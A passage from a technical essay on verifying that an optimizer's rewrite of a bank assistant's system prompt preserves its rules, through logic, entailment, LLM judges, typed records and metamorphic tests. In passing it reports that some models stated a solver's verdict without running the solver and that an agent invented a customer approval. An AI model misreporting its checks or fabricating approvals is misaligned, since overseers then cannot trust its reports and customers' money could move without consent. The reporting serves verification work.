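Which relation between the original and optimized prompts can be checked depends on how the optimizer works. The validators for SIGNAL and GCC both relied on their compilers making changes of a known kind. SkillOpt's short list of edits at each step would be much easier to check than GEPA's full rewrites, which follow no such pattern.

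An LLM judge used as the checker can give an opinion on whether two prompts are equivalent, but it cannot prove that they are. Conventional solvers are far more reliable, though not perfect. While building Alive2, Lopes and colleagues found six bugs in the solver Z3 that could make it return a wrong answer.

*Natural-Language Workflows Are Not Software Yet* (2026) extends the definitions to a system that turns a written workflow into code. The code must be a refinement of the workflow, meaning that the workflow allows every observable behaviour of the code. The argument starts from a trivial case, an agent step whose instruction is the original text unchanged. It then shows that if a workflow splits into two pieces and the code for each piece is a refinement, the code for the whole is one too. That reasoning is sound, but the system uses dry runs rather than proof to check that the split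 is right and that each piece behaves as it should, so the overall result is only as reliable as those tests.

### When the seed prompt is silent

The idea of undefined behaviour carries over to some matters the seed prompt doesn't mention, where the optimizer may make any choice. For example, the bank's prompt doesn't specify a greeting, so any polite one will do. A check that allowed no such freedom would reject almost every useful rewrite, since new instructions mostly concern things the seed prompt left open. Lopes and colleagues support undefined behaviour for a similar reason. Without it, their tool would raise too many false alarms to be practical.

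But a language's specification states which operations are undefined, and programmers know they must avoid them. A bank doesn't write down everything it leaves to the model. Its prompt has no rule against telling one customer another's balance, perhaps because the developer assumed any competent assistant would refuse.

The coding agent that Shao and colleagues studied had no written rule against producing harmful code, and it refused far less often once it had programming strategies in its context. If anything not explicitly forbidden counted as permitted, even this drop in refusals would be a correct refinement.

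Leaving a behavior out of a prompt often means accepting whatever the model does now. A developer who depends on such a default should add it to the list of constraints and measure it under both prompts, because p contains no sentence about it that a proof could start from.

### What a program can prove

A prompt program also contains parts that have a formal meaning. The table lists properties of these parts that ordinary software can prove, with examples from the bank.

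| Part | Provable property | Example | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protected text | The bytes are identical | R2's original sentence is in p' | Whether other text contradicts it |
| Program graph | Every path to one step passes through another | No path reaches the transfer tool without a confirmation step | Whether the confirmation question is clear |
| Output schema | The new format accepts only what the old one accepted | A reply with an interest rate must still fill in a "caveat" field | Whether the caveat is accurate |
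| Tool permissions | The new program may call only tools that the old one could | The assistant gains no access to other accounts | Whether it uses its permitted tools well |
| Code between prompts | The new code refines the old | The code that trims replies never cuts the caveat | The text that the model gives to the code |

All of these relations are one-way, like refinement. An optimizer may remove a tool or tighten the output format, but may not add a tool or loosen the format.

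The graph, which SAMMO already uses to represent prompt programs, allows some less obvious proofs. Suppose one model call extracts the amount and payee from the customer's message, and the program uses that output twice, once to ask for confirmation and once to make the transfer. If an optimizer splits this call into two without changing the prompt, the two calls can give different answers, so the customer might confirm one payee and the money might go to another.

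A validator can catch this without any information about the model by treating the call as a step that may return any result. In the original program, the confirmed payee and the paid payee are always the same. After the split they may differ, which is a new behaviour and therefore violates refinement. The opposite change, merging two identical calls into one, only removes possible behaviours, so it passes. Alive2 handles undefined values in LLVM the same way, since they may differ each time the program reads them.

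### Rewrites that carry a certificate

The bank can get these guarantees without trusting the optimizer. In certificate-carrying rewriting, the optimizer submits each rewrite with a certificate that describes the change, and a separate checker decides whether to accept it. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (Si and Zhang, 2026) presents CertiBlock, a system built this way for Scratch, a visual programming language used largely by children and hobbyists.

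A CertiBlock certificate lists the type of rewrite, the location of the edit, the kind of observer for whom behaviour should stay the same, and digital fingerprints of the program before and after. The checker treats these as hints. It reads both versions of the program, recomputes every condition the rewrite depends on, and rejects the rewrite if any condition fails or any error occurs.

For every type of rewrite, the declared edit must be the only structural difference between the two versions. The checker rejects any undeclared change, so it doesn't need a separate rule for every way an optimizer could misbehave.

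Whether a change is noticeable depends on the observer. Deleting a comment from a Scratch game changes nothing for a player, but someone editing the game can see the difference. CertiBlock accepts the deletion only as a rewrite that preserves what players observe.

On 300 real Scratch projects, the checker accepted at least one rewrite in 283, mostly simple clean-ups, and took less than a tenth of a second per project on average. Si and Zhang also submitted 4,278 deliberately altered rewrites, and the final checker wrongly accepted none. An earlier audit had found eight cases in which the checker wrongly accepted a rewrite and the ordinary tests missed the error. Each time, the checker had overlooked a way a change could become visible. A certificate therefore lets people trust a small checker instead of a large optimizer, but the checker still needs adversarial testing.

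For the bank, one permitted type of rewrite could be "edit the section on tone". The checker would confirm that everything outside that section is byte-for-byte identical and that the graph and the tools haven't changed. This check would work with any optimizer, including GEPA, though GEPA would waste part of its budget on versions that the checker rejects.

The bank could not get an equivalent of the rule about comments. Scratch ignores comments when it runs a game, but a language model processes every word of its prompt, so no edit to the wording is harmless by design. The certificate would prove that the optimizer changed only the section on tone, but a new line there, such as "never make customers wait", could still lead the assistant to skip a confirmation.

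### Turning rules into logic

Translating the rules into logic would give them the formal meaning that English lacks. Translation works best for rules about definite actions and quantities, such as R2 and R5. *interwhen* (2026), which generates checking code from written policies, gives "respond as soon as possible" as an example of a rule that is hard to check reliably.

*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) translates system prompts, tool descriptions and policy documents into Cedar, a language for rules about who may do what. One model writes the rules. A conventional program checks them for syntax errors, contradictions and rules that have no effect, and an LLM judge compares them with the original text. The method can deny a tool call, but it cannot control what the agent says in conversation. For the bank, it could cover R2 but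 not R1, R3 or R4.

Mondl and colleagues tested it on an agent that works with medical records, under a policy of 88 rules, 23 of which earlier researchers had coded by hand. Even with the hand-coded rules already in force, the generated policy stopped 85 of the 86 ordinary runs that tried to change a record. They attribute this to its wider coverage of the 88 rules. But a faulty policy that denied almost every change would give the same figure, and they did not measure how much useful work the agent could still do.

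Translation errors are still common. In *Know Your Limits* (2026), a study of legal text, the best model made errors in about 25.5% of cases. Most were mismatched types or faulty syntax, which a solver normally rejects. A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning is more dangerous because the solver accepts it. The same study found that some models reported a solver's verdict without running the solver, so a developer should run it outside the model.

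Amazon sells a service that checks a chatbot's answers against a company's policy and prioritizes accuracy. An, Bayless and colleagues describe it in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*. The service translates the policy into logic once, and experts can then correct the translation. Three models separately translate each answer, and the service accepts the answer only if the translations agree and the solver proves that the answer follows from the policy. The table gives results on a benchmark of 1,689 answers, 1,131 of them valid.

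| | Three translations must agree | One translation |
|---|---|---|
| Valid answers accepted | 169 (14.9%) | 317 (28.0%) |
| Invalid answers accepted | 10 | 27 |
| "Soundness" | 99.4% | 98.4% |

An and colleagues define soundness as one minus the share of *all* answers that the service wrongly accepts, so rejecting almost everything raises it. The strict version accepted 179 answers, of which 10 (5.6%) were wrong. That error rate is low for many purposes but much higher than "proof" suggests, and achieving it meant rejecting 85% of the valid answers.

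*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (2026) lists typical translation errors, including a lost negation, a reversed "if" and an omitted condition. A reversed R2 would read "if the customer has confirmed, the transfer is above 500 euros", which permits an unconfirmed transfer of any size. Another translation might omit the payee.

Several methods look for such errors. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) requires coverage, meaning that every relevant requirement has a formal rule, and faithfulness, meaning that every formal rule has a requirement that justifies it. To test faithfulness, a model that can't see the original text translates each formal rule back into English, and the system compares the result with the original. *FOL-Proof* (2026) uses Z3 to compare a model's translation with one from a conventional program, which can keep several readings of an ambiguous sentence.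 *MANTRA* (2026) generates a set of checks and a model of how the tools work, then has the solver search for a sequence of actions on which they disagree.

A comparison in English can be too loose for this purpose. The grading instructions in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) allow a translation to add minor details, such as explicit bounds, if the meaning stays the same. But an explicit bound added to "confirm large transfers" determines which transfers need confirmation.

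### A proof about R2

R2 says to start no transfer above 500 euros until the customer has confirmed the amount and the payee. Let a be the amount in euros, let s mean that the assistant starts the transfer, and let c mean that the customer has already confirmed both items. Then

old rule: (s and a > 500) ⇒ c

new rule: (s and large(a)) ⇒ c.

The rewrite preserves R2 if the old rule allows everything the new rule allows, that is, if the new rule implies the old one. As in the compiler example, the solver looks for a case that satisfies the new rule but breaks the old one.

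Suppose the translator reads "large" as above 1,000 euros. An unconfirmed transfer then breaks the old rule if it is above 500 euros and satisfies the new rule if it is at most 1,000. The solver returns an amount that meets both conditions, such as 600 euros. A reviewer who doesn't read logic can still see that an unconfirmed transfer of 600 euros is a problem.

The translator also has to decide what "confirm" covers and when it must happen. The table shows how the verdict depends on these choices.

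| "Large" means above | What the customer confirms | When | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 euros | Amount and payee | Before the start | Counterexample: 600 euros, unconfirmed |
| 500 euros | Amount only | Before the start | Counterexample: 600 euros, payee unconfirmed |
| 500 euros | Amount and payee | At any time | Counterexample: 600 euros, confirmed after the start |
| 500 euros | Amount and payee | Before the start | Proved |
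| 300 euros | Amount and payee | Before the start | Proved, because the new rule is stricter |

If the translator leaves "large" undefined, the solver can assign it any meaning, including one under which 600 is not large, so it again returns a counterexample. This is the safest way to treat a vague word, because the rewrite fails until somebody gives a threshold.

The proofs in the two "proved" rows apply to formulas, and the English sentence is the same in all five rows. The solver does not show that the task model, or a customer, would read "large" as above 500. A translator that has just read the old rule might well choose that threshold because it makes the two rules match.

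Errors can also cancel out. If the translator omits the payee from both rules, the solver will correctly prove that the two formulas agree, and the bank will get no warning that it has lost half of R2. Using the same model for both translations makes this more likely. The bank can reduce the risk by having a person check the old rule's formula once and reusing it for every later rewrite, much as Amazon's service separates the policy from the answers.

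Even with perfect translations, the proof doesn't show that the model obeys the rule. In the bank's invented test results, the assistant broke R2 in one of 100 conversations under the original prompt, even though that prompt's rules are trivially identical to themselves. A new wording with the same logical meaning could raise that figure.

The formula can constrain the assistant's actions only if code outside the model checks it before each transfer. That code needs a trustworthy value for c. Cedar does not store earlier requests, so the bank's software would have to record the confirmation and supply it with each request. The record should come from the customer's own click or message, because an agent can invent an approval, as one did in the inbox experiment.

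## Comparing the two texts for meaning

Few rules are as easy to turn into logic as R2. For the others, the bank needs a weaker way to check whether the optimized prompt still states the rule. It can compare the two texts, which requires no test conversations and shows which rule went missing.

### Key phrases and embeddings

A key-phrase check searches p' for words that belong to a constraint. It gives the same result every time and would detect that R4 is missing. Its result for R2 depends on the phrase. A search for "transfers" matches "Confirm large transfers", but a search for "500 euros" does not. The phrase "500 euros" also matches "Transfers above 500 euros need no confirmation", which reverses the rule, and fails to match "Before sending more than EUR 500, get the customer's approval of the sum and the recipient", which keeps it. The survival of 61 of 63 key phrases in Han and Kim's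 experiments is therefore weak evidence that the requirements kept their meaning.

Words of obligation make especially poor search terms. In *The Deontic Gap*, Hart (2026) found that AI-written text uses "must", "should" and "have to" less often than human-written text does. A proposer may replace "must" with a plain command, which preserves the constraint, or with softer wording, which weakens it. A check that searches for "must" would reject both changes.

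A crude keyword search can still work when a rule disappears entirely. In Chen's compaction experiments, agents broke the rule in 1% of the 207 episodes where a keyword check found it in the shortened history, and in 43% of the 360 where the check didn't find it. Rules are harder to check this way when an optimizer rewords them.

Searching for keywords can also help the bank draw up its list of rules, though someone has to sort the results. Wang and colleagues searched software bug reports for phrases such as "do not", "unless requested" and "preserve". They collected 1,610 paragraphs and, after annotation and checking, had 126 usable constraints.

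An embedding model handles paraphrase better. It turns a text into a vector, a list of numbers, and texts on similar subjects get similar vectors. Testers usually compare two vectors a and b by their cosine similarity:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|).

The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way. A tester picks a threshold, say 0.8, and accepts any rewrite that scores above it. The version of R2 with "EUR 500" would probably pass.

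Many rewrites that reverse a rule would still get a high embedding similarity score, because the subject stays the same. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example about research grants, in which changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. No minimum similarity score could accept the harmless change here and reject the reversal. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that most general-purpose embeddings failed a simple comparison of this kind.

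Embeddings also barely reflect differences in numbers. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With three-digit whole numbers, like the 500 in R2, the average was 50.6%. Newer models may do better, and matching a question to an answer differs somewhat from comparing two rules. But a bank that relied on embeddings could easily miss a change from 500 to 900 euros.

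Embeddings are more useful for finding the sentence in p' that most resembles R2, so that a stronger method can compare the two.

### Entailment in one direction

One text entails another if anyone who accepts the first must also accept the second. An entailment model takes two texts and estimates the probabilities that the first entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. These models mostly learn from statements, so a tester would first rewrite each instruction as a statement, such as "The assistant uses at most 120 words."

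The direction matters:

| Old rule | New text | New entails old | Old entails new |
|---|---|---|---|
| R5: at most 120 words | At most 100 words | Yes | No |
| R4: add to any quoted interest rate that it may change | Tell the customer that any interest rate you quote can change | Yes | Yes |
| R2: no transfer above 500 euros until the customer has confirmed the amount and the payee | No transfer above 500 euros until the customer has confirmed the amount | No | Yes |
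| R1: no share tips, refer to an adviser | *(absent)* | No | Yes |

The bank wants p' to entail each constraint on its list, which is refinement applied to sentences. That test accepts the first two rows and rejects the last two. Testing whether the constraints entail p' would instead accept every weakening, and even an empty prompt, because any rule entails a text that contains no requirements.

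Some tools require each text to entail the other, which amounts to equivalence and is too strict here. A two-way test would reject the 100-word limit and, if applied to whole prompts, any new advice on how to search the documents. The one-way test still accepts an overly strict rule such as "Refuse any question that mentions shares and refer the customer to an adviser", so the list of constraints must keep its entry on harmless questions.

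Many entailment models can read only a few hundred words at once, so a tester has to split a long prompt and take the best match:

retained(c) = the highest probability, over all sentences s in p', that s entails c.

Comparing the texts one sentence at a time misses a rule that the optimizer has split across two sentences, such as "Ask the customer to confirm the amount and the payee. Do this before any transfer above 500 euros." Comparing groups of neighbouring sentences helps if the two parts of the rule remain close together.

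The best accuracy figure comes from *D-Judge* (2026), which used a two-way entailment check on rewritten model replies. People judged whether each of 100 rewrites gave the same amount of actionable information as the original, and 90.0% of those the check accepted did. The check was also more accurate than an embedding threshold of 0.8. If each of the bank's five rules had an independent 10% chance of being falsely accepted, the probability that all five were intact would be 0.9^5, or about 0.59. A reply can also keep its information while losing the kind of detail that matters in a rule, so the true figure for rules could be worse.

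Entailment models also confuse mentioning something with asserting it. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) describes a model that took "The sales associate accused the girl of stealing" to entail that the girl stole. A model could make the same error by accepting a line in p' such as "Customers often believe that we confirm the amount and payee of every transfer above 500 euros" as a statement of R2.

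### Asking an LLM judge

An LLM judge can read the whole prompt, so it can combine sentences and take context into account, but this doesn't necessarily make it better. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) reports tests on answers with increasing amounts of factual damage, in which splitting each answer into sentences and running an entailment model tracked the damage more reliably than LLM judges did.

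How the tester asks the question makes a large difference. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) built 500 pairs of clinical notes, each with one clean note and one flawed copy. Some flawed copies omitted a fact from the consultation, and others added a false fact or altered a true one. Across eight simple judge designs, the flawed copy was rated lower in 79% to 94% of pairs for additions and alterations, counting ties as half. For omissions the range was 50% to 63%, where 50% is chance. The best design reached 69% when the omitted fact was entirely absent from the note, but only 53% when the note restated it elsewhere. "Confirm large transfers" poses a related problem, because enough of R2 remains that a judge could mistake it for the full rule.

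Fox and colleagues suggest that an open question such as "is anything missing?" gives the model nothing specific to check, because an omission leaves no text to point at. Detection improved when the judge listed the facts and then looked for each one. One version of this procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and 2.7% of the clean ones. A single prompt that GEPA had evolved to follow the same procedure flagged 36.9% of the notes with omissions and 6.2% of the clean ones. These detection rates are low, but the judges had to find dozens of facts in a conversation, whereas the bank already has its list of rules and can ask about each one directly.

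A judge model can still miss deleted rules when it has both versions side by side. According to Fox and colleagues, the models in *AbsenceBench* (2025) were given an original document and an edited copy and found insertions well, but their scores fell by an average of 56.9% on omissions. An ordinary file comparison lists every deleted sentence without error, so the judge is better used to check whether p' states the deleted rule somewhere else.

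Wang and colleagues used a closed question of this kind. Their judge read one constraint and one summary and decided whether a reader could recover the constraint as a stated instruction. Paraphrases counted as retained. A person who labelled 50 summaries without seeing the verdicts agreed with the judge on all of them, and a second judge agreed with the first on 98.5% of 1,985 summaries. Most of those summaries had probably lost the constraint completely, so they were easy to judge. Under its instructions, the judge also had to count a weakened rule as lost only if an assistant could no longer recover it, so a judge might count "Confirm large transfers" as retained.

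Chen's figures are less reassuring. The judge and the keyword check agreed on 83% of episodes. When three judges from different model families labelled 81 episodes, pairs of them agreed on 62% to 83%, and one judge called every rule dropped. Raw agreement can hide such a failure because the majority vote marked 63 of the 81 rules as dropped, so a judge that always answers "dropped" agrees with the majority 78% of the time. With that judge on the panel, the majority vote could be "survived" only when both other judges chose it. This is a cautious rule for a safety check, but a bank should choose it deliberately. Before relying on a judge, the bank should test it on rewrites whose correct verdicts are known, including some that preserve the rules.

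A yes-or-no question about the whole rule also leaves the judge to decide what counts as a change. In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) had people compare reworded safety policies on six separate points: force, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and implied threshold. All three annotators had to agree that all six were unchanged. The bank's R1 fails on at least three of these. "Refuse" has become "avoid", "which shares to buy" has become "detailed investment advice", and there is a new exception for customers who ask directly. A judge could check each of the six points in a separate call.

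Extra information can make a judge worse. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges whether an answer cited a technical standard that a newer one had replaced. The judges saw the text of both standards and, in some runs, a line from a record of replacements. When that record was missing the relevant entry, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 1 of 24 outdated citations, compared with 23 from the texts alone. GPT-5.5 caught 9, down from 23. Warning the judges that the record was incomplete restored most of the lost catches for three of the four, but also led to some false alarms. If the bank gives its judge both prompts and an automatically extracted list of changes, the judge may likewise assume that anything missing from the list did not change. It would be safer to also run the judge without the list.

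### Negation, modality, exceptions and numbers

Recent models handle plain negation fairly well. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared an LLM judge with three human annotators on 240 examples covering four forms of negation and found that the judge's labels closely matched the annotators' labels.

Wording and order still affect weaker models. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) found that accuracy differed greatly depending on whether the same negation was written as a prefix or as the word "not". It also cites an audit by Elkins and Chun in which open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under simple negation. In *Not What You Meant* (2026), models answered questions about small sets of logical rules, each presented in four equivalent orders. Three open models changed their answer on 54% to 67%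 of the sets, and frontier models on at most 15%. The two weakest models also tended to answer yes or no when the correct answer was "cannot be determined". A judge needs to have that option and use it when it applies, such as when asked whether "Confirm large transfers" covers a transfer of 600 euros.

Modality is the strength of a requirement, such as "must" versus "should". *Deontological Keyword Bias* (2025) found that models reliably treat sentences with "must" or "have to" as more binding than the same sentences with "recommend" or "suggest". Smaller differences are harder to detect. Weng and colleagues changed "must not" to "should avoid" in a policy that judges were applying to records of agents' behaviour. The share of verdicts that changed differed by −2.5 to 6.1 percentage points from the share that changed when the same policy was rerun, depending on the judge. Switching to a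 policy with more lenient language throughout changed 32% to 71% of verdicts. The judges were not asked to compare two versions of the policy, so the result doesn't show that they would overlook the difference if asked, but it suggests that a tester should ask about modality explicitly.

Exceptions cause trouble when they are nested. In *Confidently Wrong*, Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026) tested rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong answer in 7 of 68 scenarios about an invented spacecraft law. The researchers reran each of those seven scenarios ten times, and the model was wrong all 70 times, so a majority vote over repeated runs would not have helped. A prompt that warned about the problem fixed three of the seven errors but introduced 20 new ones in the opposite direction.

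By April, the error rate on the same scenarios had dropped from 10% to 1.5% under the same model name. That is an improvement, but it also shows that a judge's accuracy, measured once, may not hold later. Simpson and colleagues work for a company that is deploying a rule engine as an alternative to such models, so they have an interest in the comparison. The bank's R1 has only one exception, so its judge's task is easier.

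The bank can check the numbers with ordinary code instead of a model. The code extracts the 500 and the 120 from both prompts and compares them. A person or a judge then only has to confirm that each number still belongs to the same rule.

### Typed records

The most structured method extracts each rule into a record with fixed fields and compares the records. In *Compress the Context, Keep the Commitments*, Trukhina and Vashkelis (2026) propose a framework for this called Context Codec. They designed it to shorten prompts and chat histories while keeping every commitment that could change whether a later answer is correct.

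Each record has nine fields:

- type, such as goal, constraint, preference or safety boundary
- subject, for example external software libraries
- predicate, the property or relation in question, for example "allowed"
- value, for example "false"
- modality, such as must, should, may or forbid
- scope, the part of the task that the rule covers
- evidence, the place in the source text that states it
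- confidence, from 0 to 1, that the extraction is right
- risk if the record is lost

A normalization step then maps different wordings to the same entries. "No external libraries" and "don't use libs" both become: external libraries, allowed, false. The identity of a record consists of four normalized fields:

id(a) = norm(type, subject, predicate, scope).

Two records with matching identities are equivalent if their values are equivalent, and they conflict if their values are incompatible, as with "allowed: false" and "allowed: true".

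The main measure is Critical Atom Recall, where an atom is a record. If A_c is the set of critical records in the original and A(z) is the set recoverable from the new text z, then

CAR = |A_c ∩ A(z)| / |A_c|.

A weighted version counts important records more heavily. Trukhina and Vashkelis also name eight kinds of error, shown here with invented examples from the bank.

| Error | What happens | Example |
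|---|---|---|
| Omission | A critical record disappears | R4 is absent |
| Weakening | A firm rule becomes vague | R2 becomes "Confirm large transfers" |
| Mutation | A value changes | 500 euros becomes 900 euros |
| Polarity flip | A negation disappears or reverses | "Say which shares to buy" |
| Scope error | The rule attaches to the wrong thing | The 120-word limit covers only replies about transfers |
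| Temporal or decision error | A rejected or outdated choice returns | A threshold that the bank abolished last year reappears |
| Hallucinated commitment | A false requirement appears | "Refuse any question that mentions shares" |
| Safety-boundary erasure | A refusal, policy limit or privacy condition disappears | R1 is absent |

The records for the bank's two prompts might look like this. Every record has the type "constraint", and the table leaves out evidence, confidence and risk.

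| Rule | Record from p | Record from p' | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Share tips; allowed: false; must; all conversations | Detailed investment advice; allowed: false; should; unless asked directly | No |
| R2 | Transfer before amount and payee confirmed; maximum: 500 euros; must; all transfers | Unconfirmed transfer; maximum: "not large"; must; all transfers | No |
| R3 | Lack of an answer in the documents; disclosed: true; must; all questions | The same | Yes |
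| R4 | Warning that rates may change; included: true; must; quoted rates | None | No |
| R5 | Length of reply; maximum: 120 words; must; all replies | The same | Yes |

Two of five records survive, so recall is 2/5 = 0.40. With invented weights of 5 for R1 and R2, 3 for R3, 2 for R4 and 1 for R5, weighted recall is (3 + 1)/16 = 0.25. Recall also depends on how finely the extractor divides the rules. If it splits R1 into a refusal and a referral, and R2 into confirming the amount and confirming the payee, unweighted recall falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. The list of missing records is therefore more useful to the bank than the ratio.

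R3 counts as retained in all of these figures, although p' also contains "Always give a definite answer". The extractor would probably file that line under a different subject, such as "definite answers", so the identities wouldn't match and the rules wouldn't flag a conflict. Added instructions don't lower recall either, so it doesn't detect a new instruction to refuse harmless questions.

Modality is a field in the record, but the tests for identity and equivalence don't use it. If p' said that the assistant *should* add the warning about interest rates, the record could match R4 on every field those tests use. The normalization step partly accounts for modality by choosing between "allowed" and "required", which might catch a change from "must" to "may". A change from "must" to "should" could still pass, even though weakening is on the list of errors. But if p' tightened R5's limit from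 120 words to 100, the framework would count R5 as lost because the values differ.

Both problems come from testing for equivalence, and a one-way test would fix them. An old record would count as preserved if p' contained a record with the same subject and predicate, a value at least as strict, a modality at least as strong and a scope at least as wide. This test checks, field by field, whether p' entails the rule. Ordinary code could do most of the checking once the records exist.

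Extraction remains the weak point, as Trukhina and Vashkelis stress. If an extractor independently finds each of the five rules in p with probability 0.95, it finds all five with probability 0.95^5, or about 0.77. Missing a rule in p' only causes a false alarm, but missing one in p drops it from the comparison, so a person should check the seed prompt's records once, as with the logical formulas.

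For automatic use, Trukhina and Vashkelis suggest a confidence score that combines five signs, including whether an exact passage supports the record and whether independent extractors agree. They call their weights illustrative. They would also keep the original text beside any record marked as relevant to safety, whatever its score. This seems to be the better protection.

They tested the framework on only five prompts and chat histories, with 12 to 15 commitments each. Ordinary prose summaries kept an average of 61% of the commitments, while structured prose, a standard data format and their own notation kept all of them. But the two of them chose the commitments, wrote the shortened versions and scored the results, so the perfect recall is weak evidence of how an automatic extractor would perform. They acknowledge this and propose a better test, in which a separate model rebuilds the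 records from the shortened text alone. They also worked through how the measure should respond to five deliberate errors, including a deleted rule, a changed number and a reversed permission, but they did not include a softened "must".

### When a rule survives but loses its force

Even when p' still states a rule, the rest of the prompt can make the model follow it less often.

Direct contradictions are the easiest to detect, since an entailment model or a judge can compare every rule with every sentence. A chat assistant's prompt of average length has roughly 300 sentences, so five rules need 1,500 comparisons. If the checker wrongly reports a contradiction 1% of the time, a reviewer gets about 15 false alarms per rewrite. Some lines also work against a rule without contradicting it, as "never make customers wait" does with R2.

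The order of a prompt's text can matter even when the content is identical. Weng and colleagues moved a policy's exceptions from the rules they belonged to into a section at the front, and human annotators certified that the meaning was unchanged. Three small judge models changed 6.4% to 9.1% more of their verdicts than when the policy stayed the same. A larger model, GPT-5.6-sol, did not show this increase. These models graded agents, but a task model also has to apply written rules to particular cases, so an optimizer that only reorders a prompt could plausibly affect how well the model follows it.

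Instructions with no obvious connection can also interfere with each other. In *Instruction Bleed*, Lin and Liu (2026) studied an agent that scores how well a candidate's CV fits a job, on a scale from 1 to 5. Its prompt consists of modules, separate text files that the software joins together. Lin and Liu left the scoring module alone and changed the others in three ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored 12 job descriptions three times under each of the four versions, including the original, for a total of 144 trials.

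| Change to the other modules | Average change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Added 200 lines about evaluating recipes | −0.03 | −0.19 to +0.11 |
| Added an irrelevant job category to the shared rules | +0.17 | +0.03 to +0.31 |
| Changed headings, symbols and order | −0.08 | −0.25 to +0.08 |

Only the new job category had a detectable effect. The effect was 0.63 standard deviations of the paired score differences, which statisticians usually call medium. No recommendation changed under any version.

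This is modest evidence for interference. It comes from one model and 12 job descriptions, and the edit was more relevant to the scoring than "irrelevant" suggests. Lin and Liu had edited a table of job categories, and they chose the CV score as their main measure because it depends most directly on that table. The recipes, which really were unrelated, made no measurable difference. For the bank, a new line about investment products is therefore more likely to threaten R1 than a new line about greetings. A text comparison limited to the scoring module would have passed all three versions, because the module's wording was identical in each.

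## Testing behaviour before and after the rewrite

Comparing the two prompts cannot show how the assistant behaves under each, so the bank also has to run the assistant with both. A language model can easily write thousands of customer questions to use as inputs, but deciding whether each reply is acceptable is harder.

In software testing, an oracle is a way to tell right outputs from wrong ones, and the oracle problem is the lack of one. The bank has an oracle for its 200 scored questions because somebody wrote down the right answers, but it has none for a new conversation about a transfer. Terragni (2026), in *From Untestable to Testable*, explains why writing more answers rarely solves this problem for language models. Several replies may be acceptable, the best one depends on the context, the model may answer differently next time, and human labellers may disagree.

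Constraints make the problem easier, since a tester only has to check whether a reply breaks the rule. Counting words is enough for R5 (at most 120 words), but for R1 someone has to decide whether "many of our customers hold shares in X" is a share tip.

### Relations instead of right answers

Terragni traces metamorphic testing to a 1998 report by T. Y. Chen, S. C. Cheung and S. M. Yiu. A tester runs a program on two or more related inputs and checks whether the outputs are related as they should be. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, define a metamorphic relation for a program f as

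R_in(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ R_out(f(x₁), …, f(xₙ)), with n ≥ 2.

Whenever the inputs satisfy the relation R_in, the outputs must satisfy the relation R_out. The standard example is a program f that squares numbers. If x₂ = −x₁, then f(x₂) must equal f(x₁). A program that returns 9 for 3 and −9 for −3 violates this requirement, so the tester can tell it is wrong without knowing the square of 3.

A program that returns 0 for every number satisfies the relation, so satisfying it doesn't show that a program is correct, although violating it does reveal a fault.

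### What LLMORPH found

Cho and colleagues searched 1,024 papers on testing language software and found 44 that defined a total of 191 metamorphic relations. They built 36 into a tool called LLMORPH. Under typical relations, paraphrasing a text or adding spaces to it should leave the answer unchanged. They ran about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, which have all since been superseded.

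One example in Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026), *LLMORPH*, closely resembles the bank's R3 (say so when the documents hold no answer). GPT-4o read that a cirque is the area where a glacier forms. It then had to name features that glaciers form, or write "unknown" if the text didn't contain the answer. It correctly answered "unknown" at first, but answered "cirque" after the tool added random spaces to the input.

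On average, the models broke a relation in 18% of tests. GPT-4 had the lowest rate, at 14%. Averages for single relations ranged from 0% to 80%. Three people inspected more than 900 of the failures and judged about 62% to be real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Because the test questions came from labelled datasets, Cho and colleagues could also check the model's answer to each original question. The shares below are approximate.

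| | Original answer right | Original answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Relation held | 53% | 27% |
| Relation broken | 11% | 10% |

The relations flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong original answers, or 27%. The other wrong answers mostly stayed wrong in the same way when the input changed, like the program that always returns 0. But the labels alone would have missed the 11% of cases in the lower left.

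*Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) surveys 93 studies published up to April 2026. In one study, small changes to yes-or-no questions flipped more than 30% of a model's answers in some settings. In another, minor demographic changes broke up to a third of the metamorphic relations in systems that answer from retrieved documents, as the bank's assistant does. The survey also covers newer tests for agents, which compare the state an agent leaves behind and ignore its wording. These tests suit R2, where the bank cares whether the money moved before the customer confirmed.

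LLMORPH keeps the prompt fixed and changes the input. For an optimizer, the tester also has to change the prompt. Three relations are useful here.

### The same request under both prompts

The first relation compares p and p' on one input. For every input x to which constraint c applies,

M obeys c on x under p ⇒ M obeys c on x under p'.

Suppose a customer writes "Send 800 euros to my landlord." Under p, the assistant repeats the amount and the payee and waits for confirmation. If it starts the transfer at once under p', it violates the relation. This test doesn't require anyone to write a reference reply, and the assistant may word its question differently under p'. It may also ask for more than R2 requires, because the relation, like refinement, runs one way.

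The relation excludes inputs on which the assistant already broke the rule under p. The table applies it to the invented counts given earlier for the bank, with 100 items per constraint.

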